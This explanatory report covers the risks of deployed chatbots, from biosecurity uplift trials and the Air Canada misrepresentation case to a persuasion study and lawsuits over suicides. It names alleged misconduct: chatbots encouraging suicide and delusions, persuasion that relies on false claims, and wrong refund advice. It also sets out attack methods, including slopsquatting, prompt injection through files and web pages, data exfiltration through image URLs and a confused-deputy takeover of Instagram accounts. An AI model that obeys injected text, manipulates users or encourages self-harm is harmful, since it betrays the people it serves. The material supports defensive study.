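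SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers experiments that have gone wrong, was one of the eight sets. Each question has several statements, usually between four and ten, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no false ones. Novices with the internet scored 5.1 per cent, novices with chatbots 27.7 per cent, and virologists 22.2 per cent. The virologists had the internet but no chatbots, and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge that an attacker might need without requiring anyone to plan an attack.

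Models often did better without a human partner. On a test of general molecular biology, a model working alone scored 49 per cent, experts scored 33 per cent, and novices who could consult several models scored 25 per cent. The novices sometimes failed to ask for the right thing or overruled a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

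The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard academic questions, on which novices with chatbots scored 28 per cent and the best model scored 21. But a few participants had found questions from this set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The result is therefore weak evidence that people add something to the models.

The chatbots didn't help with one task, in which participants had to solve a problem in virus design and were all given the published paper it was based on. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the chatbot group 53, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect that a chatbot would mostly have helped participants find the right source, which they already had. If so, a chatbot helps less when somebody already has a good document. This is tentative, because the researchers accidentally left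 out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. But many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory work that a provider would want its model to discuss, such as a failed experiment. Letting those questions through isn't necessarily a failure of the safeguards, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse.

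In both trials, the people with chatbots could also use the internet. This matches the museum's situation fairly well, since a visitor who uses its chatbot can also open a search engine. But Zhang and colleagues also gave their novices Gemini Deep Research, which, unlike a plain chatbot, can search the web.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Written questions already contain the details that matter, so a novice can paste one into a chatbot and get a good answer. In Active Site's laboratory, participants had to notice that something looked wrong, describe it, judge the reply and act on it. Hong and colleagues think novices often lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

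In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a person with several models often did worse than a single model working alone, even though the whole task was on a screen. People therefore lose some of the model's help during the conversation itself, and they may lose more in the laboratory.

The way researchers count success also widens the gap. Someone who answers half of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly scores far better than most virologists, but someone with a 50 per cent chance of getting each step of a procedure right, and one try at each, will complete four steps in a row only about 6 per cent of the time. Active Site's participants could retry as often as they liked, but they had only eight weeks, and failing at one task could keep them from starting another.

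Text also seems to be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavy users of the chatbots did no better at growing cells than light users, and 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Over the weeks, people with chatbots came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

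*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university-level biology could gain more from a chatbot than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site's data show no such pattern, but its participants all had little training, and the researchers could check for the pattern only in the cell-growing task. Anthropic has tested experts with doctorates. Hindustan Times reports that they worked much faster with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone, and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments, but all the plans still contained critical errors that would have made the experiments fail.

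This makes it hard to say which attackers should worry providers most. A complete novice may gain a lot on written tasks and still fail in the lab. An expert gains speed but was already more likely to succeed, and far fewer experts than novices want to cause mass death. Someone in between, such as a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses, could plausibly gain more than either, but the published trials provide the least evidence about this group.

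### Choosing what to compare the chatbot with

Both trials kept AI-written answers out of their control groups' search results. Active Site blocked them, and Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a Google tab that doesn't show AI answers. The trials therefore compared chatbots with the kind of search engine people used before 2023, which is the right comparison for finding out what language models as a whole have added to an attacker's abilities.

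A search engine is the wrong baseline for a company deciding whether to launch one more chatbot. Its potential attackers can already read AI-written answers above their search results, use other chatbots, or download an open model and run it privately. Compared with what these tools already provide, the new chatbot adds less, and the museum's adds almost nothing. Attackers are just as capable under this comparison, but more of their capability counts as something they already had.

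Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how this choice can affect a safety assessment. Beam is an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download. Reflection rates its risk as "Limited" for biological attacks, chemical attacks, cyber attacks and loss of control over the model. The company defines that rating partly by comparison with similar open-weight models. A Limited rating therefore means that Beam adds nothing material to the risk those models already create, which is not necessarily low.

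As part of its assessment, Reflection ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Participants in both groups had to rely entirely on their assigned model. A specialist marked each plan against an expert-written list of 14 things that a workable plan should contain, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

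The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Nearly all of that gap came from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and treats the trial as only one piece of evidence, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

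That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody attempted the task with only the internet, so the trial can't show how much either model helped. The many zeros are somewhat reassuring, since they suggest that most novices can't get a useful plan out of these models in an afternoon. But a single success could do enormous harm, so the few attackers who might succeed matter more than the typical one, and the person who scored 56 is hard to dismiss as an outlier. With ten people in each group, we can't tell whether this person had unusual skill, unusual luck, or a model that occasionally gives much better help.

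Reflection's comparison is reasonable for its own release decision, because withholding Beam would not have removed Kimi K3 from anyone's computer, and the two have similar knowledge. On the text-only questions in a newer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 52 per cent, Kimi K3 50.5 per cent and experts 21 per cent. Beam is barely an advance on Kimi K3, but comparing only the two models leaves out the very large advance of both over a virologist without a chatbot.

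Small advances can also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model makes a certain attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model. A trial with 20 people would be far too small to detect that change, and a developer could honestly call it immaterial. After ten releases, the attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, but if every developer had used the latest rival as its baseline, none would have reported an increase of more than 10 per cent. The next developer can now use Beam as a baseline.

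Developers could avoid this by reporting two comparisons. One, with the best tools already available, would show what the new release adds. The other, with a fixed baseline such as the internet without any AI, would show how much AI adds in total. The second comparison would often overstate the risk of releasing a model, since withholding it wouldn't undo the earlier releases. It would still be useful to governments and to companies that screen DNA orders, because they have to deal with the total risk.

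### Newer models and other crimes

Laboratory trials take so long that their results usually describe models that companies have already replaced. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published reflections on the Active Site trial by one of its senior authors. The trial took a team of four more than a year of full-time work, and the author thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost. According to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months before the trial's results. Active Site has planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but according to the newspaper, models will probably have improved again by the time its results come out.

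Tests of the models alone are much quicker, but they are becoming harder to interpret. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish well between models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, the ones specialists consider relevant to real-world risk. It is therefore unwise to treat the mid-2025 trial as an upper limit for current models, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

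Even a much larger effect in the laboratory might not increase the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which chatbots made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast is only informed opinion, which can be wrong. In the same exercise, before they learned the trial's results, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. But it makes sense that a fivefold improvement in one part of an attack would have a smaller effect on the whole, since some attackers would still fail at other parts.

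None of these biology results applies directly to hacking or fraud. Someone who asks a plain chatbot for help with malicious code can run the code, paste in the error message and try again within a minute. Someone writing a fraudulent email needs no laboratory, because writing the text is most of the work. The gap between doing well on paper and succeeding in practice should therefore be narrower for these crimes. But criminals can already buy hacking software and copy emails that have worked before, so the baseline without a chatbot is also higher.

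Many cyber tests also don't measure how much a chatbot helps a person. Reflection had Beam attempt 50 hacking challenges without human involvement, issuing up to 1,000 commands in each. A high score in such a test shows what a model can do when somebody connects it to a computer and leaves it to work. A visitor to the museum's website would have to copy each command out of the chat, run it and report the result. To learn how much the chatbot helps, researchers would have to give the same challenges to people with and without a plain chatbot. A comparable test for fraud would count how many recipients each group deceived, since a persuasive-looking email does damage only if somebody believes it.

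## What can go wrong when people act on a plain chatbot's answers

Schulhoff tells operators of simple chatbots that the worst they can suffer is embarrassment. He is mainly thinking of people who trick a chatbot and post a screenshot. But most users ask a question because they want the answer, and then they rely on it. That can go badly even if the chatbot has no secrets to leak and no one attacks it.

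### A refund that Air Canada didn't offer

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the website's chatbot, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought flights there and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time. Air Canada refused because it didn't give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

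The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, and relied on contract terms that it never produced. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

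Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making an inaccurate or misleading statement that someone reasonably relies on, losing money as a result. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. There was no security failure, because nobody had attacked anything.

The sum is small, but a thousand customers with the same complaint would have cost the airline about $650,000. The decision is well known, but it is a limited guide to the law. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because Air Canada never produced its contract, the case doesn't settle how much a well-drafted disclaimer would protect an operator. The chatbot also may not have used a language model. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

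That last point hardly weakens the case as a warning, since Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the museum's chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that the building has step-free access, the visitor could make a similar argument about his wasted train fare. He would still have to show that the museum owed him a duty of care and had been careless.

### Software packages that models invent

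Moffatt lost money because of a mistake that nobody set out to exploit, but in programming, attackers can learn which mistakes a model tends to make and wait for people to act on them.

Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A programmer types an install command with a package's name, and the computer fetches whatever the registry holds under that name. Installing a package can also run its code. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

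Language models repeatedly told people to install a Python package called huggingface-cli, when the correct name was huggingface_hub. PyPI had no package called huggingface-cli until Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, registered the name and uploaded an empty package. The Czech article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports that it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated programs also download packages, so the figure doesn't show how many programmers were fooled. Alibaba copied the invented install command into the documentation for one of its projects.

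Lanyado's package was harmless, but an attacker could follow the same steps:

1. The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions and notes any package it recommends that doesn't exist.
2. He registers that name and uploads malicious code under it.
3. A programmer asks a similar question, and the model recommends the same name.
4. She runs the install command, and the attacker's code runs on her computer.

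This is known as *slopsquatting*, after "slop", a word for poor AI output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a misspelled version of a popular name. The attack works with a chatbot that meets all of Latio's conditions, because the programmer runs the command herself. The chatbot has no private data, its software doesn't run anything, and the attacker never enters the programmer's conversation.

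*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent names of software packages. The researchers gave programming questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code required and which would suit the original question. They then checked the names against the package registries' lists from January 2024.

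The models recommended 2.23 million packages, counting repeats, and 19.7 per cent of them didn't exist. There were 205,474 different names among the invented packages. OpenAI's models, the only commercial ones in the test, invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they recommended, compared with 21.7 per cent for the open models.

An attacker needs the model to repeat its mistake. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The model repeated the name all ten times for 43 per cent of the questions and never repeated it for 39 per cent. The names that recur every time are valuable to an attacker, who can find them by asking a question more than once.

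Newer models still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for OpenAI's models in the original study. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8 per cent, higher than both Anthropic models but within the range of the other four. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' products.

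Churilov is an independent researcher whose work is still a preprint, but he is unusually open about his mistakes. His earlier versions gave higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong, and he lists every number that changed. But the comparison with 2024 is less exact than he suggests. He took names from install commands and the code itself, whereas Spracklen and colleagues relied heavily on asking the models to list packages. The newer models may also have been trained on the 2024 questions, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

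### An answer that wasn't on the web

The claim that a chatbot only repeats public information is wrong when the model recommends an invented package, because there is usually no such package for a search engine to find. Spracklen and colleagues examined 76,489 invented Python names and found that only 133 belonged to packages that had once existed and were later deleted. Another 8.7 per cent were the names of real JavaScript packages, so the models had confused the two languages. Most of the rest were not near-misspellings of real package names.

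A name that a model invents can spread to public sources. In October 2025, a model made up an npm package called react-codeshift. According to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026), 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub came to refer to it because people copied and translated the instructions without checking them. A programmer who searched for the name to check it would then have found many projects that seemed to confirm the package was real.

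Attackers have started to use the method. SC Media's *PhantomRaven malware distributed via npm package registry* describes malware that stole developers' login credentials. Its distributor used both misspelled and AI-invented package names, so we can't tell how many victims installed it on a chatbot's advice. The security firm CrowdStrike hadn't seen the stolen data for sale. It thought the distributor, who claims to hunt for software flaws for rewards, mainly used the data to find such flaws.

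Churilov's figures suggest that such attacks are still uncommon. Somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in his data within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed, and he didn't inspect the contents of 22 others. Researchers also register names to keep attackers from getting them. Between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent of the models' answers contained an invented name, so if the registered names come up about as often as the others, roughly one answer in 3,000 or 4,000 would include a registered name. The risk is small for someone who asks a single question, but greater for a company whose programmers ask thousands.

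The harm falls on the programmer and her employer, and possibly on anyone who uses the software she builds. For them it is a security failure, because an attacker may steal their passwords. The company that runs the chatbot may lose nothing. Schulhoff puts invented facts under safety or capability because no attacker causes them. That is true of the model's mistake, but it doesn't account for an attacker who prepares to exploit the mistake.

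Checking that a package exists before installing it gives limited protection. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) explains that a name the model invented will pass this check once an attacker has registered it, and that the attacker can also write convincing documentation. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that programmers run on their own computers. Half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to real but low-quality packages on PyPI, so checking only for existence would have let them through. Their detector also looks at a package's name and registry record, though a suspicious-looking package isn't necessarily malicious.

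Spracklen and colleagues retrained one DeepSeek model on answers without invented packages. The rate at which it invented packages fell from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but its score on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent. An employer can avoid this trade-off by letting its programmers install only packages that somebody has reviewed.

### Changing people's minds

A programmer can at least check whether a recommended package exists. It is harder to protect people from a chatbot used to change their opinions, because there may be no single false statement to catch.

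*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Many of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. In four experiments, they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

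The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of people moved opinion relative to the control group and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

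The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the subjects, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had spent years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

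The AI's advantage seems to come from delivering far more claims in a conversation. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than the coached debaters. The model had the same training in both versions, so its knowledge can't explain the difference. Public availability has almost nothing to do with this result either, because the debaters could look up the same facts and had time to do it.

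More worryingly, the claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

A plain chatbot has no information about its users except what they type, which would seriously limit its ability to persuade them if persuasion depended on a detailed profile of each person. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that one study found messages tailored to someone's psychology much more persuasive, while an earlier study led by Hackenburg found only small effects from tailoring and larger ones from packing answers with facts. A chatbot can pack its answers with facts without private data.

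These experiments don't show that a chatbot can permanently change what people believe. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants had also agreed to join a paid study and talked for a median of 10 to 14 minutes, depending on the experiment. Someone who can close the window may be harder to persuade. But a fraudster, or a campaign on the eve of an election, only needs the effect to last a day.

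The researchers had told the AI to persuade people, and the museum's chatbot won't campaign for anything unless someone tells it to. That would most likely be the operator, whom Latio and Schulhoff treat only as a possible victim. The museum could properly have its chatbot ask visitors for donations. If the chatbot then made up claims about what their money would achieve, it would mislead them, and the museum might be held responsible, as Air Canada was. Even then, the museum's security would be intact, because the chatbot would be doing what its operator had asked.

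### Lawsuits over suicide and violence

Families have alleged that ChatGPT caused much worse harm than financial loss. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Thubron summarises both sides in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety.

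OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It blames what it calls his misuse of the product, pointing out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. It also says that, according to his conversations, he had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and had asked people around him for help without getting it. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT just as OpenAI had programmed it to act. The conversations OpenAI cites are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account of them.

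Seven more lawsuits were filed in California in the same month as OpenAI's reply, and others have followed. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT encouraged the manic thinking that led to his suicide attempt. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's lawsuit over her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases on 16 October 2026.

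One of the three is about Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died at 15. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims. They say that he had no history of mental health problems, that three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy turned dark, and that 23 days before his suicide he asked it directly about ending his life. They complain that OpenAI alerted nobody.

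These are allegations, and courts don't test them by accepting a lawsuit. An early ruling may also establish little. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate says that ChatGPT convinced him she was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the lawsuit because Adams's estate had brought a separate case in a California state court. Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the two cases raised different questions. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

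Cases like these also can't show how often a chatbot makes things worse. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. It may have helped others, who have no reason to sue. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without a chatbot, and they can't run that comparison as an experiment when the outcome is suicide.

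Schulhoff has said that a user who can only hurt themselves is "not really a problem". This is reasonable advice for protecting a company's data from attackers, but it is wrong as a judgement about harm, and the lawsuits show why even a company should hesitate to rely on it. If the allegations are true, the people who died were victims of a safety failure, not attackers harmed by their own tricks. OpenAI now faces lawsuits, which are more serious than embarrassing screenshots whether or not it wins. The allegations also contradict the claim that a user can hurt only himself, because they give Adams no part in the conversations that her son's estate blames for her death.

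The families mainly object that the chatbot encouraged someone or agreed with his delusions, or that the company did nothing when he was in danger. The fact that information about suicide is publicly available doesn't answer most of these complaints. A search engine might show the same person the same facts, but it wouldn't spend weeks agreeing with his beliefs about his mother.

### Old harms and ordinary remedies

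Someone who thinks plain chatbots are low-risk can accept all of this and reply that most of these problems are older than chatbots. Long before language models existed, attackers registered misleading package names, canvassers and fraudsters persuaded people, and companies were held responsible for careless statements. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, calls the Air Canada decision an incremental development of the law on automated tools. On the low-risk view, operators need ordinary care more than a new kind of security.

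This is mostly right for the museum. It can tell its chatbot to discuss only art and visits, which removes nearly all the risk from invented packages, since few people will try to get programming help from a museum. It can put the rules on refunds and access in the chatbot's instructions, or have the software show a fixed, staff-written answer whenever someone asks about them. It can also correct mistakes that customers find. After Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

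However, narrowing the subject doesn't prevent mistakes within it. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about the airline's own fares, the sort of question an airline would want it to answer. Corrections are also less dependable with a language model than with a web page. The museum can fix a sentence on a page once, and every later visitor sees the new version. A model writes each answer afresh, so staff have to ask the question many times, in different words, to check that the correction worked. Corrections made elsewhere may not reach the model at all. Churilov found that his models still suggested at least 23 package names under which the registries had already found and removed malware.

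A provider of a general assistant can't narrow the subject as much, because people use the assistant for everything, but the provider can still change how the model responds to a user at risk. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the Raine lawsuit, although it relaxed some of its other mental health restrictions a month later. A distressed visitor may also write to the museum's chatbot, simply because its chat window is open. If the chatbot is instructed to decline every subject except art, that visitor could receive only a polite refusal, so the museum's staff should add a crisis line number.

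## How the risk changes when documents, web access and tools are added

Operators often add features to a plain chatbot once it is running. Suppose that over a year the museum's staff give their chatbot a cache, a memory of past conversations, access to the museum's files, the ability to include links and pictures in its answers, web search, a way to run code, and finally the power to change ticket orders. The provider's model can stay the same throughout, but these additions change who can put text into the context, what the model can read, and what the system can send or change.

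Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow only the right people's instructions, so the operator has to design the system around the answers to those questions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Anything the museum's software fetches is added to the same text as the staff's instructions and the visitor's messages. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces both the usefulness and the weakness of models to this. People can tell a model what to do in ordinary language, but the model may also act on instructions in a web page, an email or a picture. If a visitor asks for a summary of a page that contains a command, the model may describe the command or carry it out. The result can change from one attempt to the next because the model picks its words partly at random.

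An operator can tell the model to ignore any commands in documents, but that warning is part of the same input as the documents, so an attacker can write text that overrides it. Schulhoff studied such warnings in his first HackAPrompt competition in 2023 and considers them the worst defence.

Training helps more with some requests than with others. Schulhoff points out that a provider can train a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but an email assistant has to send emails most of the time and refuse only when something is wrong. An attacker's request to forward a bill can look exactly like the user's. He thinks this is probably why, in his studies, it was much easier to attack agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, than to get weapons information out of a chatbot.

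A defence can pass its developers' own tests and still be weak. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises the study of 12 defences in which Schulhoff took part. Five of the 12 stopped every attack that was fixed in advance. Automated attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded against the same five between 71 and 99 per cent of the time.

Even a defence that really stopped 99 per cent of attempts would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent for 500. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing. A real attacker learns from failures, which improves the odds of success, but each attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

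Even companies with a strong incentive to solve prompt injection say they haven't. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, also called it unsolved in October 2025, when the company launched a web browser with a built-in agent. Newer models are still vulnerable. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes prompt injections that got coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run unauthorised code, with models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

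Schulhoff's rule from Lenny's Podcast is that a user can make a system leak any data it can access and take any action it can perform. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since a model will often refuse, but it means the designer doesn't have to guess when. Once a system reads emails or web pages, "user" has to include anyone who can put text where the model will read it.

### The museum's chatbot, one addition at a time

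In this table, each row keeps the abilities of the rows above it.

| Addition | Who can put text into the context | What the model can newly read | What the system can newly send or change | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain chatbot) | The visitor | The staff's instructions and this conversation | An answer to this visitor | A dangerous or misleading answer |
| Shared cache | The visitor | Nothing | Answers to later visitors | One visitor's planted answer misleads many others |
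| Memory of past conversations | Also earlier visitors | Past conversations | Nothing | A stranger reads about a visitor's diagnosis |
| Internal documents | Also anyone whose text the staff file | The museum's files | Nothing | A thief learns when a borrowed painting will travel |
| Links and images | No one new | Nothing | Requests from the visitor's browser to outside servers | Private text reaches an attacker without a click |
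| Web search | Also anyone with a website | Web pages | Search queries and page requests | A web page makes the chatbot send out internal files |
| Code execution | No one new | Whatever the computer running the code can reach | Programs on that computer | An attacker steals the museum's passwords or shuts down its website |
| Account actions | No one new | Ticket orders and customer records | Refunds, orders and customers' email addresses | Attackers take over accounts or claim refunds in bulk |

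The museum can keep one visitor's planted answer out of the shared cache by caching only answers that the staff have approved.

Stored conversations affect the model only if the software puts them back into its context. Logs that the model can't read need the same protection as any other database. But if the chatbot looks up old conversations to help returning visitors, the software must fetch only the current visitor's own conversations. A museum whose visitors don't log in can't identify them, so it shouldn't offer this feature.

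Giving the chatbot the published catalogue adds little risk, because the museum already gives the catalogue away. If the chatbot is also given a folder of loan agreements, then by Schulhoff's rule any visitor could read them, whatever the instructions say about confidentiality. The museum has to restrict the search itself, so that the software never passes the model a document that this visitor may not see. The files also contain text that staff didn't write. A dealer could hide a command in a letter offering a painting for sale, and the model would read it months later when a curator asked about recent offers.

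#### Links and images

Adding links and pictures to a chatbot's answers gives the system a way to send data out, even though it looks like a design choice. To display a picture, a browser requests it from the server named in the picture's address. If an attacker gets the model to write an address that points to the attacker's server and contains private text, the browser sends that text as soon as it tries to load the picture.

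EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, worked through this kind of request. Copilot can read an employee's emails and files. A stranger's email could make it send out private data from those emails and files without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it hadn't affected any customers.

Almost a year later, a similar problem turned up in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. According to Willison, its agents could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images loaded from outside servers. When the user opened such an email, the image requests could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

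An answer can also carry code, which is why web developers escape text before displaying it. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that they had made Lenovo's support chatbot write an answer containing a script. Lenovo's software stored the conversation without escaping it, so the script could run in the browser of a support employee who later opened the conversation, and steal the credentials that kept the employee logged in. This attack lets a visitor to the chatbot target the operator's own staff. Lenovo has since fixed the problem.

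The ChatGPT flaw involving the MathLive library also depended on how a browser handles displayed content. Willison explains that an attacker could have used a shared ChatGPT link to steal private data from any signed-in user who opened it, or to act in that user's account. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison thought was a bit low.

#### Web search

Once the museum adds web search, an outsider can get his text to the chatbot by publishing a page that it might read. Before that, he had to get the text into the museum's files or persuade a visitor to paste it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. On Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff described how text on a web page had made the assistant leak the user's account data. Researchers reported the problem and Perplexity said it had fixed it, but the flaw was still there,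 and the same thing happened again. Schulhoff doubts that a company can fix this kind of problem without removing much of what makes the browser useful.

Web search creates a risk even if the museum has given the chatbot no files. If a visitor mentions a diagnosis, the context contains private data, and the model could include it in a search query or a page address.

#### Code and accounts

The attack on MathGPT, the website whose server ran code written by GPT-3, shows how much code execution can expose. An entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), records that the intruder reached the server's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, and the site's OpenAI key. He also carried out a denial-of-service attack and could have spent the site's whole budget for calls to the model. The developers replaced the key, which made the stolen one useless, and began filtering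 certain prompts. Filtering prompts is weak protection for a server that still runs whatever code the model writes.

Meta's support chatbot, which the company had advertised as a protection against account takeovers, had power over Instagram accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that hackers had abused the chatbot for months. *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the number of accounts above 20,000, far more than the few famous victims in the first reports.

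The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* relays a security site's description of the case as a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. The attackers couldn't change the email address on somebody else's account, but the chatbot could, and it did so for people who hadn't logged in. The software should have required confirmation from the old address or from a device Meta had already verified, which would have prevented the model's mistake from having any effect.

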